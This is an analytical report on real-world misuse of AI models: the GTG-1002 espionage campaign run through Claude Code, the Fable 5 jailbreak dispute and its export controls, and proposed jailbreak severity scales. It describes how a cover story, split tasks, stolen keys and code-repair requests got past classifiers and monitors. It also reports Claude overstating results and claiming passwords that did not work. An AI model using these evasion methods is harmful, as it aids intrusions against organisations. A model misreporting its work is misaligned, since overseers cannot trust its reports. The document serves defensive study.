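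Each part made up for a weakness in another. The cover story gave a reason to probe a company's network, and splitting the work kept most agents from learning enough to doubt the story. The tools did much of the specialised work, so Claude didn't have to invent new ways of breaking in. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, told Congress that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques.

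### How much of the work Claude did

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work of carrying out the attacks. The operators chose the targets and approved the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, the use of stolen passwords inside a network, and the final choice of which data to take. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic estimated that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign.

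Claude's share of the work depends on how it is measured. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes on review. Humans contributed about 3% to 5% of the time in these examples, but they made the most important decisions.

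None of these figures includes building the software that directed the agents. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part of the operation and took a lot of human work. But the group could reuse the software on every target, so the effort per target would have fallen as the campaign grew. Klein estimates that without this automation, the campaign would have needed about ten people.

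Claude also made the operators' work harder. They had to check its results because it overstated its findings, claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as important discoveries. If some of the approval steps existed only because the group couldn't trust Claude, more reliable models would make those steps unnecessary.

### What each layer of defence could see

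The requests would have looked like ordinary security work to a monitor that checked them one at a time. The client's permission is the only difference between a security test and a crime, and neither Claude nor a classifier could confirm that permission from the text of a request.

Most of the agents' sessions would have revealed little more, because each agent received a small job with no explanation of its purpose. The coordinating work was more revealing, because Claude kept track of the campaign over several days and wrote files listing the systems it had found, the passwords it had stolen and the data it had extracted. A monitor that read those files could have reconstructed a whole intrusion. But an authorised tester gives a client much the same report, so the monitor would still have needed a reason to doubt the cover story.

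The range of targets suggested that the work was not legitimate security testing. A security firm might test a bank, but it would be unusual for one to test a bank, a chemical manufacturer and government agencies in several countries at once. A monitor could notice this only by linking activity across targets, and some of that activity may have come from different accounts.

The speed of the requests was weaker evidence of misuse than it first appeared. Anthropic's announcement originally said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, but the company corrected this the next day to thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second. No person could work that fast, but a legitimate program running several agents could, so the corrected rate is much easier to mistake for normal use than the original one.

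Counting the group's techniques wouldn't have helped much either. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared GTG-1002 with other accounts that Anthropic had banned. The group used 30 techniques from a standard catalogue of hacking methods, while the median was 16. Several accounts that Anthropic rated low-risk had used more than 30. GTG-1002 stood out because its agents connected the techniques into a working intrusion.

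Anthropic's own monitoring caught the group within two weeks of its first confirmed attack, according to Graham's testimony, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). An automated system raised the alarm, and staff began to investigate immediately. Anthropic's systems include cyberattack classifiers and YARA rules, which are patterns that security teams write to recognise malicious software. Over the next ten days, staff traced the campaign, banned accounts as they found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Sustained activity seems to have triggered the alarm, and the full pattern across accounts emerged only during the investigation.

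Two weeks was long enough for the group to do a lot of damage. Ten nine-hour working days would have given it 90 hours, and the two stages that Anthropic timed took Claude at most ten hours in total. The group also attacked several targets at once.

The victims also had a chance to detect the attacks themselves, because scans and logins with stolen passwords leave traces on a network whether a person or an AI model carries them out. SC Media suggests that the low success rate could mean either that the victims' defences worked well or that the AI-driven approach had serious limitations. Anthropic says it warned the victims and does not mention any that had already raised the alarm.

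After the campaign, Anthropic improved its classifiers and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier. By June 2026, it was also blocking some requests in real time on its most capable models, according to Guru and colleagues. Tasks common to attackers and defenders now go through a programme that verifies security professionals, which gives Anthropic outside evidence that users are who they say they are, where GTG-1002's operators had offered only their word.

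### Objections from security researchers

Critics complained most about the lack of indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as server addresses, that let other organisations search their own networks for the same attacker. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that the report contained no actionable intelligence and that existing security products could already detect the techniques it described. The Stack quotes a consultant who rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Anthropic did not answer BleepingComputer's requests for technical information, according to the copy of the BleepingComputer article in the AI Incident Database.

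Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with the company. Graham testified that these partners included other leading AI developers. This may have protected the partners, but it did not help small companies outside the agreements, and it gave independent researchers no way to check Anthropic's account. Anthropic has since become more open, publishing indicators for several of the cases it disclosed in September 2026.

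Other critics questioned how autonomous the attacks had been (Ars Technica, *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous*, 2025). Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the case but pointed out that outsiders still didn't know which tasks Claude had accelerated, how often people had stepped in, or how reliable its results were. Klein agreed that the operation was "not fully automatic". The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called it "partially autonomous", which fits the evidence better than Anthropic's claim of a cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention".

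Guru and colleagues later answered some of Easterly's questions. They reported that Claude decided for itself what to probe next and adapted to systems it didn't expect, while a person directed the final download of data. Their account clarifies how the work was divided, but it comes from the same company and doesn't establish how often Claude's results were right.

Anthropic also stood to benefit from the story, which Daniel Card, another security researcher, called "marketing guff". Anthropic ends the report by arguing that defenders need Claude because attackers can misuse it, and Graham used his testimony to call for limits on China's access to advanced chips. A Chinese group that uses Claude to do the work of ten people is a useful example for both arguments. But Anthropic also admitted that its safeguards had failed and that its model had invented results. Its motives are a reason to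 want independent evidence, but they don't show that the account is wrong.

The attribution to China is the hardest part for outsiders to check. Klein cited overlaps with earlier Chinese operations and targets that suited China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also worked mostly from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday, but this is weak evidence because a group could fake its working hours. Klein said he couldn't disclose everything the company knew. SC Media noted that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed the attribution at the time.

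Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a product whose American owner was likely to catch them. She suggested that they wanted publicity to send a message to Washington. A simpler explanation is that Claude was good at the work and the group expected to finish before Anthropic noticed. Chinese-speaking hackers continued to use Claude in 2026, after the disclosure showed them the risk.

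### Whether such combinations are common

Three months earlier, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) had described other serious misuse of Claude Code. One case was a large extortion operation, which people directed much more closely than GTG-1002's operators directed theirs. In another, a criminal with only basic coding skills sold ransomware made with AI.

Guru and colleagues provide the best evidence on how often people combine methods as GTG-1002 did. They examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026.

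| Use of the model | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware or other attack capabilities | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised system | 56% |
| Weakening or evading security software | 55% |
| Moving between machines inside a victim's network | 6.5% |

Most of the 832 attackers used Claude to prepare for an attack. Only 54 used it to move through a network, one of the activities that distinguished GTG-1002. The median account used 16 techniques, so the other attackers' work was not necessarily simple. Eighty percent of the attackers had misused Claude Code, so its use was not unusual.

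The study can't show how common such campaigns are. Like any developer's own records, it probably underrepresents well-disguised campaigns. But it also includes only accounts that Anthropic knew enough about to classify, so a large campaign, which leaves a detailed record, is more likely to be included once Anthropic catches it.

The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the increase, and the ratings come from Anthropic's own formula. Guru and colleagues also found more people with low or moderate skills using Claude in live attacks. Technical skill was a poor guide to an attacker's overall risk. Its correlation with the rest of the risk score was only 0.28, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation.

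Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports similar observations from late 2025, when attackers were using AI to research targets, deceive people and develop malware faster.

Later in 2026, more attackers were running campaigns like GTG-1002's. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described several that the company had disrupted since December 2025. The table compares three of them with GTG-1002's.

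| Group | Operators | Organisations targeted | Reported successes | Work that agents did with little supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Chinese state-sponsored group, according to Anthropic | About 30 | A "handful" | Exploring networks and sorting stolen data |
| GTG-20006 | Russian-speaking espionage group | More than 20 | Took email from at least eight | Rebuilding malware after security products detected it |
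| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates | About 50 | Took data from or entered at least three | Searching for unknown software flaws |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 | Entered at least 14 | Finding weaknesses, exploiting them and stealing data |

Anthropic concludes that GTG-1002's methods have spread to every class of attacker it investigated. It also warns that these cases were the most notable it found, not typical misuse. They show that a lone activist or a pair of students can now take part in such operations, but they don't show what share of attackers do. Anthropic adds that people directed every step of several of the most serious intrusions, so a less autonomous attack isn't necessarily less harmful.

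Part of the evidence now comes from outside Anthropic. In July 2026, Microsoft published its own account of how GTG-20006 used hotel wireless networks to reach its victims. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks using AI agents, four of which succeeded. The true success rate may be lower, because failed attacks are easier to miss. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covers one of three AI-assisted campaigns that the security company TrendAI analysed.

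Free software has made it easier to copy GTG-1002, whose operators had to build their own software. In November 2026, the FBI warned that criminals had been using a freely available system of AI agents since at least August. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), the bureau said the system let people with minimal technical skill attack several targets at once. Kumari's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* describes another group that adapted a free system to look for weaknesses in organisations across Asia.

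That month, Google also reported the first case it had seen of an AI system finding and exploiting software flaws with no human involved. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the attackers' system compared software before and after a security update, worked out what the update had fixed, and attacked websites that hadn't installed it. GTG-1002's human operators had still approved the step from finding a weakness to exploiting it. Anthropic had already described a similar unsupervised system in September.

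*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that Google learned about from a server the attackers had left exposed, where a note called it a pilot. The evidence shows that the system found and exploited flaws automatically, but not that the whole operation was automated, so the headline overstates the evidence. Google also found that such systems sacrifice stealth for speed and leave traces that make them easier to detect, although it expects them to become stealthier.

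### Attacks through stolen access

Several of the later groups were harder to trace because they used other people's access to AI models. GTG-50029 ran its campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, mixing its requests with those of the keys' owners. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a victim's keys and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic says the attackers in these cases took the keys from its customers and didn't break into its own systems.

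Stolen keys undermine the measures that worked against GTG-1002. A monitor that groups requests by account may attribute the attack to an innocent company, whose long record of legitimate use makes the attacker look less suspicious. If a stolen key is cancelled, an attacker with a supply of keys can switch to another, as GTG-50029's software did automatically. The system Google found could use models from several companies and models on its operators' own computers, so no single provider could have seen all of its work.

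The owner of a stolen key may notice the theft before the provider does, because the attacker's usage appears on the owner's bill. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled cases in 2026 in which fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day, according to Help Net Security. In the worst cases, they reached $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse. A spending limit on each key would reduce the loss and cut off the attacker's access to computing power, even if neither the owner nor the provider had recognised the attack.

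## The release, suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, withdrew it three days later when the US government restricted who could use it, and brought it back on 1 July. The government was responding to a research report rather than an attack. Researchers at Amazon had found that Fable refused when they asked for a security review of software, but would find flaws when they asked it to repair the code. People disagreed about whether this was a serious jailbreak, a minor one or not a jailbreak, and the industry had no agreed way to decide.

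### Safeguards and tests before release

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but stronger safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to everyone, while it gave Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software. The shared model is unusually good at hacking. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that Mythos was the first model to complete both simulated environments the UK AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability.

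Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company doubled the number of people working on the safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead of Fable, and the user received a notice. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

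Most of those sessions were probably harmless. If one session in 10,000 is an attack and 5% of sessions trigger the classifiers, then even classifiers that catch every attack interrupt 499 harmless sessions for each one. Handing flagged sessions to Opus annoys users less than refusing them, but it also lets attackers try their flagged requests on a fairly capable model.

Anthropic also began keeping all Fable and Mythos traffic, including that of business customers, for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. If an attacker waited more than a month between steps, Anthropic would have far fewer records with which to link them.

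Outside testers tried to break the safeguards before the release. An external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Red-teaming organisations also found none on long agent tasks, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Another partner sent Fable single-turn requests for help with cyberattacks, plainly and with 30 published jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none. Anthropic's automated red-teamer had 400 turns to complete a task and could restart or rewind when a classifier blocked it. Fable resisted it better than earlier models did, though most of the tasks were simple.

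These tests were poorly suited to finding the weakness that Amazon later reported. The testers started from requests that Anthropic considered harmful, and many were looking for a universal jailbreak, but Amazon's researchers succeeded with a request that any programmer might make. A thousand hours of testing is also fairly short, since the public had needed about 3,700 hours to find a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's earlier classifiers in 2025. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak after Fable's return, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, but its search would have missed a narrow one too.

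### The public claim of a jailbreak

Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny claimed to have used several agents to obtain useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny supported the claim with screenshots and published what they said were Fable's internal instructions.

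Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly every language model, but had not got past the separate classifiers that guard against the worst dangers. It also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. SecurityWeek doesn't say which model wrote the answers that didn't come from Fable, but it may have been Opus 4.8, which takes over when a classifier flags a request.

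Part of the disagreement is over the word "jailbreak". Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must bypass the core safeguards and provide meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Three weeks later, it defined jailbreaks as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, and it counted refusal training among those safeguards. By the second definition, talking Fable out of a refusal is a jailbreak even if the answer is harmless. Refusal training may have been the main protection for requests about psychological manipulation, because Anthropic did not list that subject for its new classifiers.

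Screenshots don't show what the classifiers did, so outsiders can't use them to settle the factual part of the dispute. Anthropic reviewed recent use of the model and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its safeguards to obtain dangerous content. But only Anthropic could carry out that review, and the review could have missed an attack that looked like ordinary use.

### The Amazon finding and the export controls

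The Amazon researchers used much simpler methods. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who had created Microsoft's first bug bounty, for her opinion of their report. She describes the experiment in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, the company she runs. The researchers gave Fable open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

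Anthropic adds that Fable once produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. The two descriptions may refer to the same thing, because a good test of a repair often tries to trigger the original flaw. A script written to check that the flaw is gone could therefore show an attacker how to exploit it against anyone who hasn't installed the repair.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the finding in a phone call with the White House, according to Kahn. On Friday 12 June the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even if that person is in the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

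The controls therefore also cut off the defenders in Project Glasswing from Mythos. Amazon's technique can't have made much difference to these defenders, because Anthropic had already lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for them. On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, for a set of US organisations it had approved. It lifted the controls on both models four days later.

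Politics may have influenced the government's response. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source said the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's decision to consult her may have helped bring on the controls. One anonymous source is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to judge how dangerous the jailbreak was by the government's response.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls in the George W. Bush administration, welcomed the decision but said the affair showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop. Other developers had reason to worry that a single report could take their products off the market. Techzine's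 *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* suggests that this worry led OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, though that is the outlet's interpretation.

Anthropic could withdraw Fable within a day because it had never published the model's weights. The controls did not affect models whose weights people had already downloaded, and at least one of those models could find the same flaws.

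### How serious the finding was

During the suspension, Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable had done in Amazon's report. Many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models and had involved only routine defensive work.

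This is good evidence about the particular flaws in the report but weaker evidence about the technique. Amazon's researchers used flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves, and other models could find these. The technique wasn't needed to find those flaws, but it might still help attackers find harder ones. A more informative test would be to ask Fable to fix code containing flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. If Fable repaired them, the technique would give attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic didn't report such a test when it announced Fable's return.

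Moussouris objects that Fable was right to help, because finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the repair is the most valuable work an AI model can do for defenders. Her objection doesn't depend on what other models can do. In an interview with The Atlantic that Willison (2026) quotes, she called Fable's help "the model working as intended" and said Anthropic was not paying her. She also thought nobody could remove the behaviour without making the model worse at repairing code. She had seen a similar problem after governments added controls on "intrusion software" to international export rules in 2013. The controls were so broad that they covered ordinary defensive work, and she spent years helping to negotiate exemptions.

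She shows that the ability is useful, but not that it is harmless. As Kahn points out, Fable had to find the flaws before it could fix them, so an attacker could use the same request to look for weaknesses in other people's software. It is useful to compare how much attackers and defenders gain. Defenders can repair their own code as soon as they learn of a flaw, but an attacker who finds one in widely used software can exploit it until everyone has installed the repair.

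Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and about 100 security professionals signed it. They said Mythos-class models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks", and named American and Chinese models that could review code similarly. They also warned that the controls took the best tools away from defenders while adversaries were advancing quickly. The signatories were experienced in security, but Moussouris appears to have been the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report, so the letter is better evidence of what other models can do than of what Amazon found.

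The underlying model's capabilities are a stronger reason for caution than Amazon's examples. Techzine, which considers the bypass minor at most, admits that it knows few of the details and recalls a claim that Mythos broke into classified systems for the US National Security Agency within hours. If a model that capable has one unexpected gap in its safeguards, officials might reasonably want to check for others before the public continues using it. That could justify a short pause for testing, but it doesn't explain why the government also cut off Glasswing's defenders, who were using Mythos with Anthropic's permission.

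The public evidence suggests that what Amazon demonstrated was minor, but it doesn't show how much someone could have obtained from Fable by using the same technique on harder code.

### The safety margin

Most cybersecurity requests fall between plainly harmless and plainly criminal, and Anthropic sorts requests into four groups. Fable's classifiers should block everything in the first group, prohibited uses such as making ransomware. They should also block the second, high-risk work such as breaking into a client's network to test it, until Anthropic has better ways to confirm who the user is. They block a large fraction of the third, low-risk work that tends to help defenders, and allow the rest. They should allow the fourth, ordinary work such as debugging.

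The third group largely coincides with what Anthropic calls the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway. The margin exists because a classifier can't separate the groups perfectly. Suppose a classifier gives every request a suspicion score, and 10 out of 10,000 requests are harmful. Blocking requests that score above 80 might stop eight of the harmful ones and 50 harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 40 might stop the other two harmful requests but also block another 550 harmless ones. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model because it preferred releasing the model with too many blocks to withholding its other abilities.

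A margin also limits the damage from small jailbreaks, because an attacker who only just gets past the classifier reaches requests that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic puts the jailbreaks of Fable reported by the end of June in this category. But the classifier responds to how dangerous a request looks, and a good disguise can make a very harmful request look safe and get it past the whole margin at once.

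Requests to repair code are particularly hard to classify. Anthropic counts fixing simple or already identified flaws as ordinary work, and finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk. It wants to block Fable from finding flaws that other widely available models can't. A user who submits a file for repair may not know which kind of flaw it contains, and a classifier couldn't determine this from the request alone. A classifier that also processes Fable's answer has more information, but it would still have to estimate how hard the flaw was to find. Which flaws fall into the blocked category also changes whenever another company releases a better model.

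### The new classifier

Before Fable returned, Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases Fable may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. If the classifier missed 1% of attempts, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once, though real attempts are rarely independent. The 99% figure also applies only to that technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles a different ordinary request that leads to the same result.

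When the new classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic's tests had shown that Opus 4.8 could also find the flaws in the code from Amazon's report, so for that code the classifier may have changed which model answered more than what the user could learn. The classifier is more useful if it also stops Fable from finding harder flaws that Opus would miss.

Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it gave no figure for the increase. This partly bears out Moussouris's prediction that any repair would weaken the model for defenders. CyberScoop also expected the change to make defensive work with Fable harder. According to Stamos's letter, the safeguards were already strict enough on launch day that security professionals joked about them. They could also block people who were only reading about security.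 Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that when its writer asked Fable for recent research on jailbreaks, the classifiers passed the question to Opus.

Most of the evidence for the repair comes from Anthropic, which ran the comparison with weaker models, measured the 99% block rate and judged the remaining answers too vague to be useful. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre for AI, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed with the more general claim that they were "extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* attributes this verdict to Anthropic. Resilient Cyber says CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't claim that.

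CAISI's reported verdict also can't show that the new classifier fixed the problem, because it applied equally to the safeguards that Amazon's researchers had bypassed. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as writing that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". His statement confirms that the government was satisfied enough to allow the release, but it doesn't show how serious officials thought the original finding was.

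Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. It set up a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that obtain help with cyberattacks. The bounties Gleave describes at Anthropic and OpenAI cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a researcher with a finding like Amazon's had fewer obvious places to report it.

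The dispute over false positives continued after Fable's return. Moussouris titled a later post "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders". According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with adjusted safeguards on 1 September but continued to restrict Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners.

### Two scales for rating jailbreaks

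In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic wanted developers and governments to have a common way to decide which findings need an urgent response. The first of the scale's four axes is capability gain. Breadth measures how many different tasks the jailbreak works on. Ease of weaponization measures how little effort an attacker who knows the technique needs to turn it into an attack. Discoverability measures how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

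Adding the scores gives a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. In Anthropic's examples, reported by IT Brief, a publicly shared prompt that turns off safe behaviour across many kinds of attack would rate CJS-4, while getting a model to reproduce a harmless example from common programming tutorials would rate CJS-0.

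The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic helped to found, later released version 1.0 of its own scale. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Tom's Hardware calls the two scales "strikingly similar" but couldn't confirm that Anthropic had helped to write the Forum's. The Forum groups capability gain and scope under severity, and ease of deployment and discovery under likelihood. It invited comments until 21 December and advised people not to rely on the scale in the meantime.

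| | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 to 4. A zero ends the scoring | 0 to 3. Acts as a floor and a ceiling for the other scores |
| Breadth or scope | 0 if the technique works on only one vulnerability | 0 for one action or target, 3 for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of use | Higher if the attacker needs less skill and effort | 0 if an expert must steer it, 3 if a novice can easily run an automated attack |
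| Ease of discovery | 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted finder keeps it secret, full marks if it is public | 0 if it takes heavy spending, privileged access or special equipment, 3 if anyone can look it up |
| Final rating | CJS-0 to CJS-4. Reviewers may raise it but not lower it | Low to critical |

Amazon's finding would score very differently on different axes. It was easy to discover, since it needed only an ordinary request, and press coverage made it public. Using it took several manual steps, which would lower its score for ease of use. But if Anthropic's tests are right and weaker models offer the same help, its capability gain is zero. It would then rate CJS-0, the lowest level on Anthropic's scale, regardless of the other axes, even though it took Fable off the market for 19 days. The rating would be higher if the same technique could find flaws that other models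 miss. Settling the dispute on either scale would require the harder test that Anthropic hasn't reported.

The top and bottom of the Forum's capability scale also use different comparisons. According to Tom's Hardware, a zero means the jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing tools, while a three means the jailbroken model performs about as well as one without safeguards. A complete jailbreak of a mediocre model could fit both descriptions. The zero should presumably take priority, since the Forum says a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is meaningless for its purposes, but graders would need a clear rule.

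It also matters who does the scoring. Gleave's complaint that developers dispute the severity of outsiders' findings would still apply if the developer decided how much capability a jailbreak added. In the Fable case, the company whose product was off the market also measured the gain. Resilient Cyber suggests moving such a scale to an independent standards body and favours OWASP, a non-profit focused on software security. The Resilient Cyber writer helped found OWASP's competing scale and acknowledges the bias.

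### A rating that changes with the date

To show how the date affects a rating, Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding Log4Shell at different times. Log4Shell was a critical flaw in logging software used by a huge number of companies, and it became public in December 2021. The table applies Anthropic's definitions to a technique that its discoverer has kept secret and that finds only this flaw.

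| Axis | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Probably 4, because no other tool could find the flaw | 0, because every scanner detects it |
| Breadth | 0, because it covers one vulnerability | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | Depends on the skill and effort needed | Not scored |
| Discoverability | 0, because the technique is secret | Not scored |
| Result | Above CJS-0, and reviewers may raise it | CJS-0 |

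The model does the same thing in both cases, but the help is now no use to an attacker because defenders can already find the flaw. The 2021 column also shows why Anthropic lets reviewers raise a score. Two of the four axes are zero, although the jailbreak exposed a way into a large part of the world's computers. Anthropic lists a new critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to raise the rating, even if the technique that found it is narrow or unreliable.

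A moving baseline stops developers from treating a jailbreak as an emergency when it gives attackers only what they can already get elsewhere, but it also makes ratings go out of date. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, the ratings of Fable jailbreaks could suddenly fall to zero. Each rating would look more reassuring even though attackers would be better off than before. Ratings can also rise, because a technique that obtains nothing special from one model may obtain something new from a more capable successor. Developers would therefore need to rate old techniques again whenever they release a model.

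Resilient Cyber draws a further warning from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. The US government's cybersecurity agency recently stopped basing its repair deadlines on those scores, partly because they don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. The jailbreak scales have a similar gap. A secret technique that took months to develop scores zero for discoverability on Anthropic's scale, even if a criminal developed it and is already using it.

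### When weak findings combine

Both scales start by rating one jailbreak, but an attacker can combine several. One jailbreak might get a model to find difficult flaws but not to exploit them, while another gets it to exploit flaws that someone else has found. Each could deserve a low rating even if the two together made a serious attack possible.

Anthropic's draft partly allows for this by letting reviewers raise a rating when a jailbreak links with other unresolved findings and the combined risk is materially worse. But reviewers must know about both findings, and the other one may concern a different company's model or may never have reached a developer. The rule that ends scoring at zero capability gain makes these links harder to notice, because reviewers have less reason to track findings they have already classed as informational.

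The number of combinations also grows quickly. Fifty low-rated findings form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Staff couldn't examine them all by hand, so a developer would need to test combinations with software, as FAR.AI did with published techniques, or concentrate on findings that supply different parts of an attack.

Some combinations contain almost nothing that a scale could rate. Jones and colleagues paired a capable model with a weak one and did not have to jailbreak the capable one. The GTG-1002 campaign relied on familiar attack techniques, and many of Claude's answers would probably have scored close to zero for capability gain if rated one at a time. Anthropic's definition counts speeding up experts as a gain, but graders would have noticed that speedup only by comparing the whole campaign with what the same people could have done without Claude.

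The danger of a jailbreak also depends on where the model is deployed. Resilient Cyber notes that the same jailbreak is a far smaller problem in a customer-service chatbot than in an agent that can change a company's live systems. Developers and industry bodies can't know every tool that customers will connect to a model, so each company would have to adjust the published rating for its own system. According to Resilient Cyber, most organisations never adjusted CVSS scores in this way.

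## What the cases have in common and how defenders can plan

A severity rating applies to one finding in one system, so a company still has to decide where to monitor before anyone reports a problem. In most of the eight cases, someone could have noticed the harmful aim, but often not by checking each message separately.

| Case | Where the aim became visible | Who could see it there | Safeguard that acted | What public release added |
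|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn jailbreaks (tests) | Over a whole session | The company running the chatbot | Refusal training, which often failed | Unlimited fresh conversations |
| Split tasks (tests) | Where the attacker joined the answers | Only the attacker, unless a provider linked the requests | None in the 2024 study | New models to combine, including other companies' |
| Automated search (tests) | In a message or two, often disguised | The developer | Refusal training and blocking, which held for two of four models | A way for one person's discovery to reach everyone |
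| Spread between agents (simulation) | In the agents' messages and memories | The operator of the agents | None in the original simulation | Users' own mailboxes and documents |
| Agents with tools (competition) | In a tool call, or the combined result of several | The operator of the tools, rarely the user | Refusal training, though every model eventually failed | Text written by strangers |
| Anthropic's classifiers (public test) | In the question and answer read together | Anthropic | Input and output classifiers, which held for five days | People who found what invited testers had missed |
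| Espionage through Claude Code (real attack) | Across targets and accounts | Anthropic and, in part, the victims | Offline monitoring, then account bans | Attackers with real targets |
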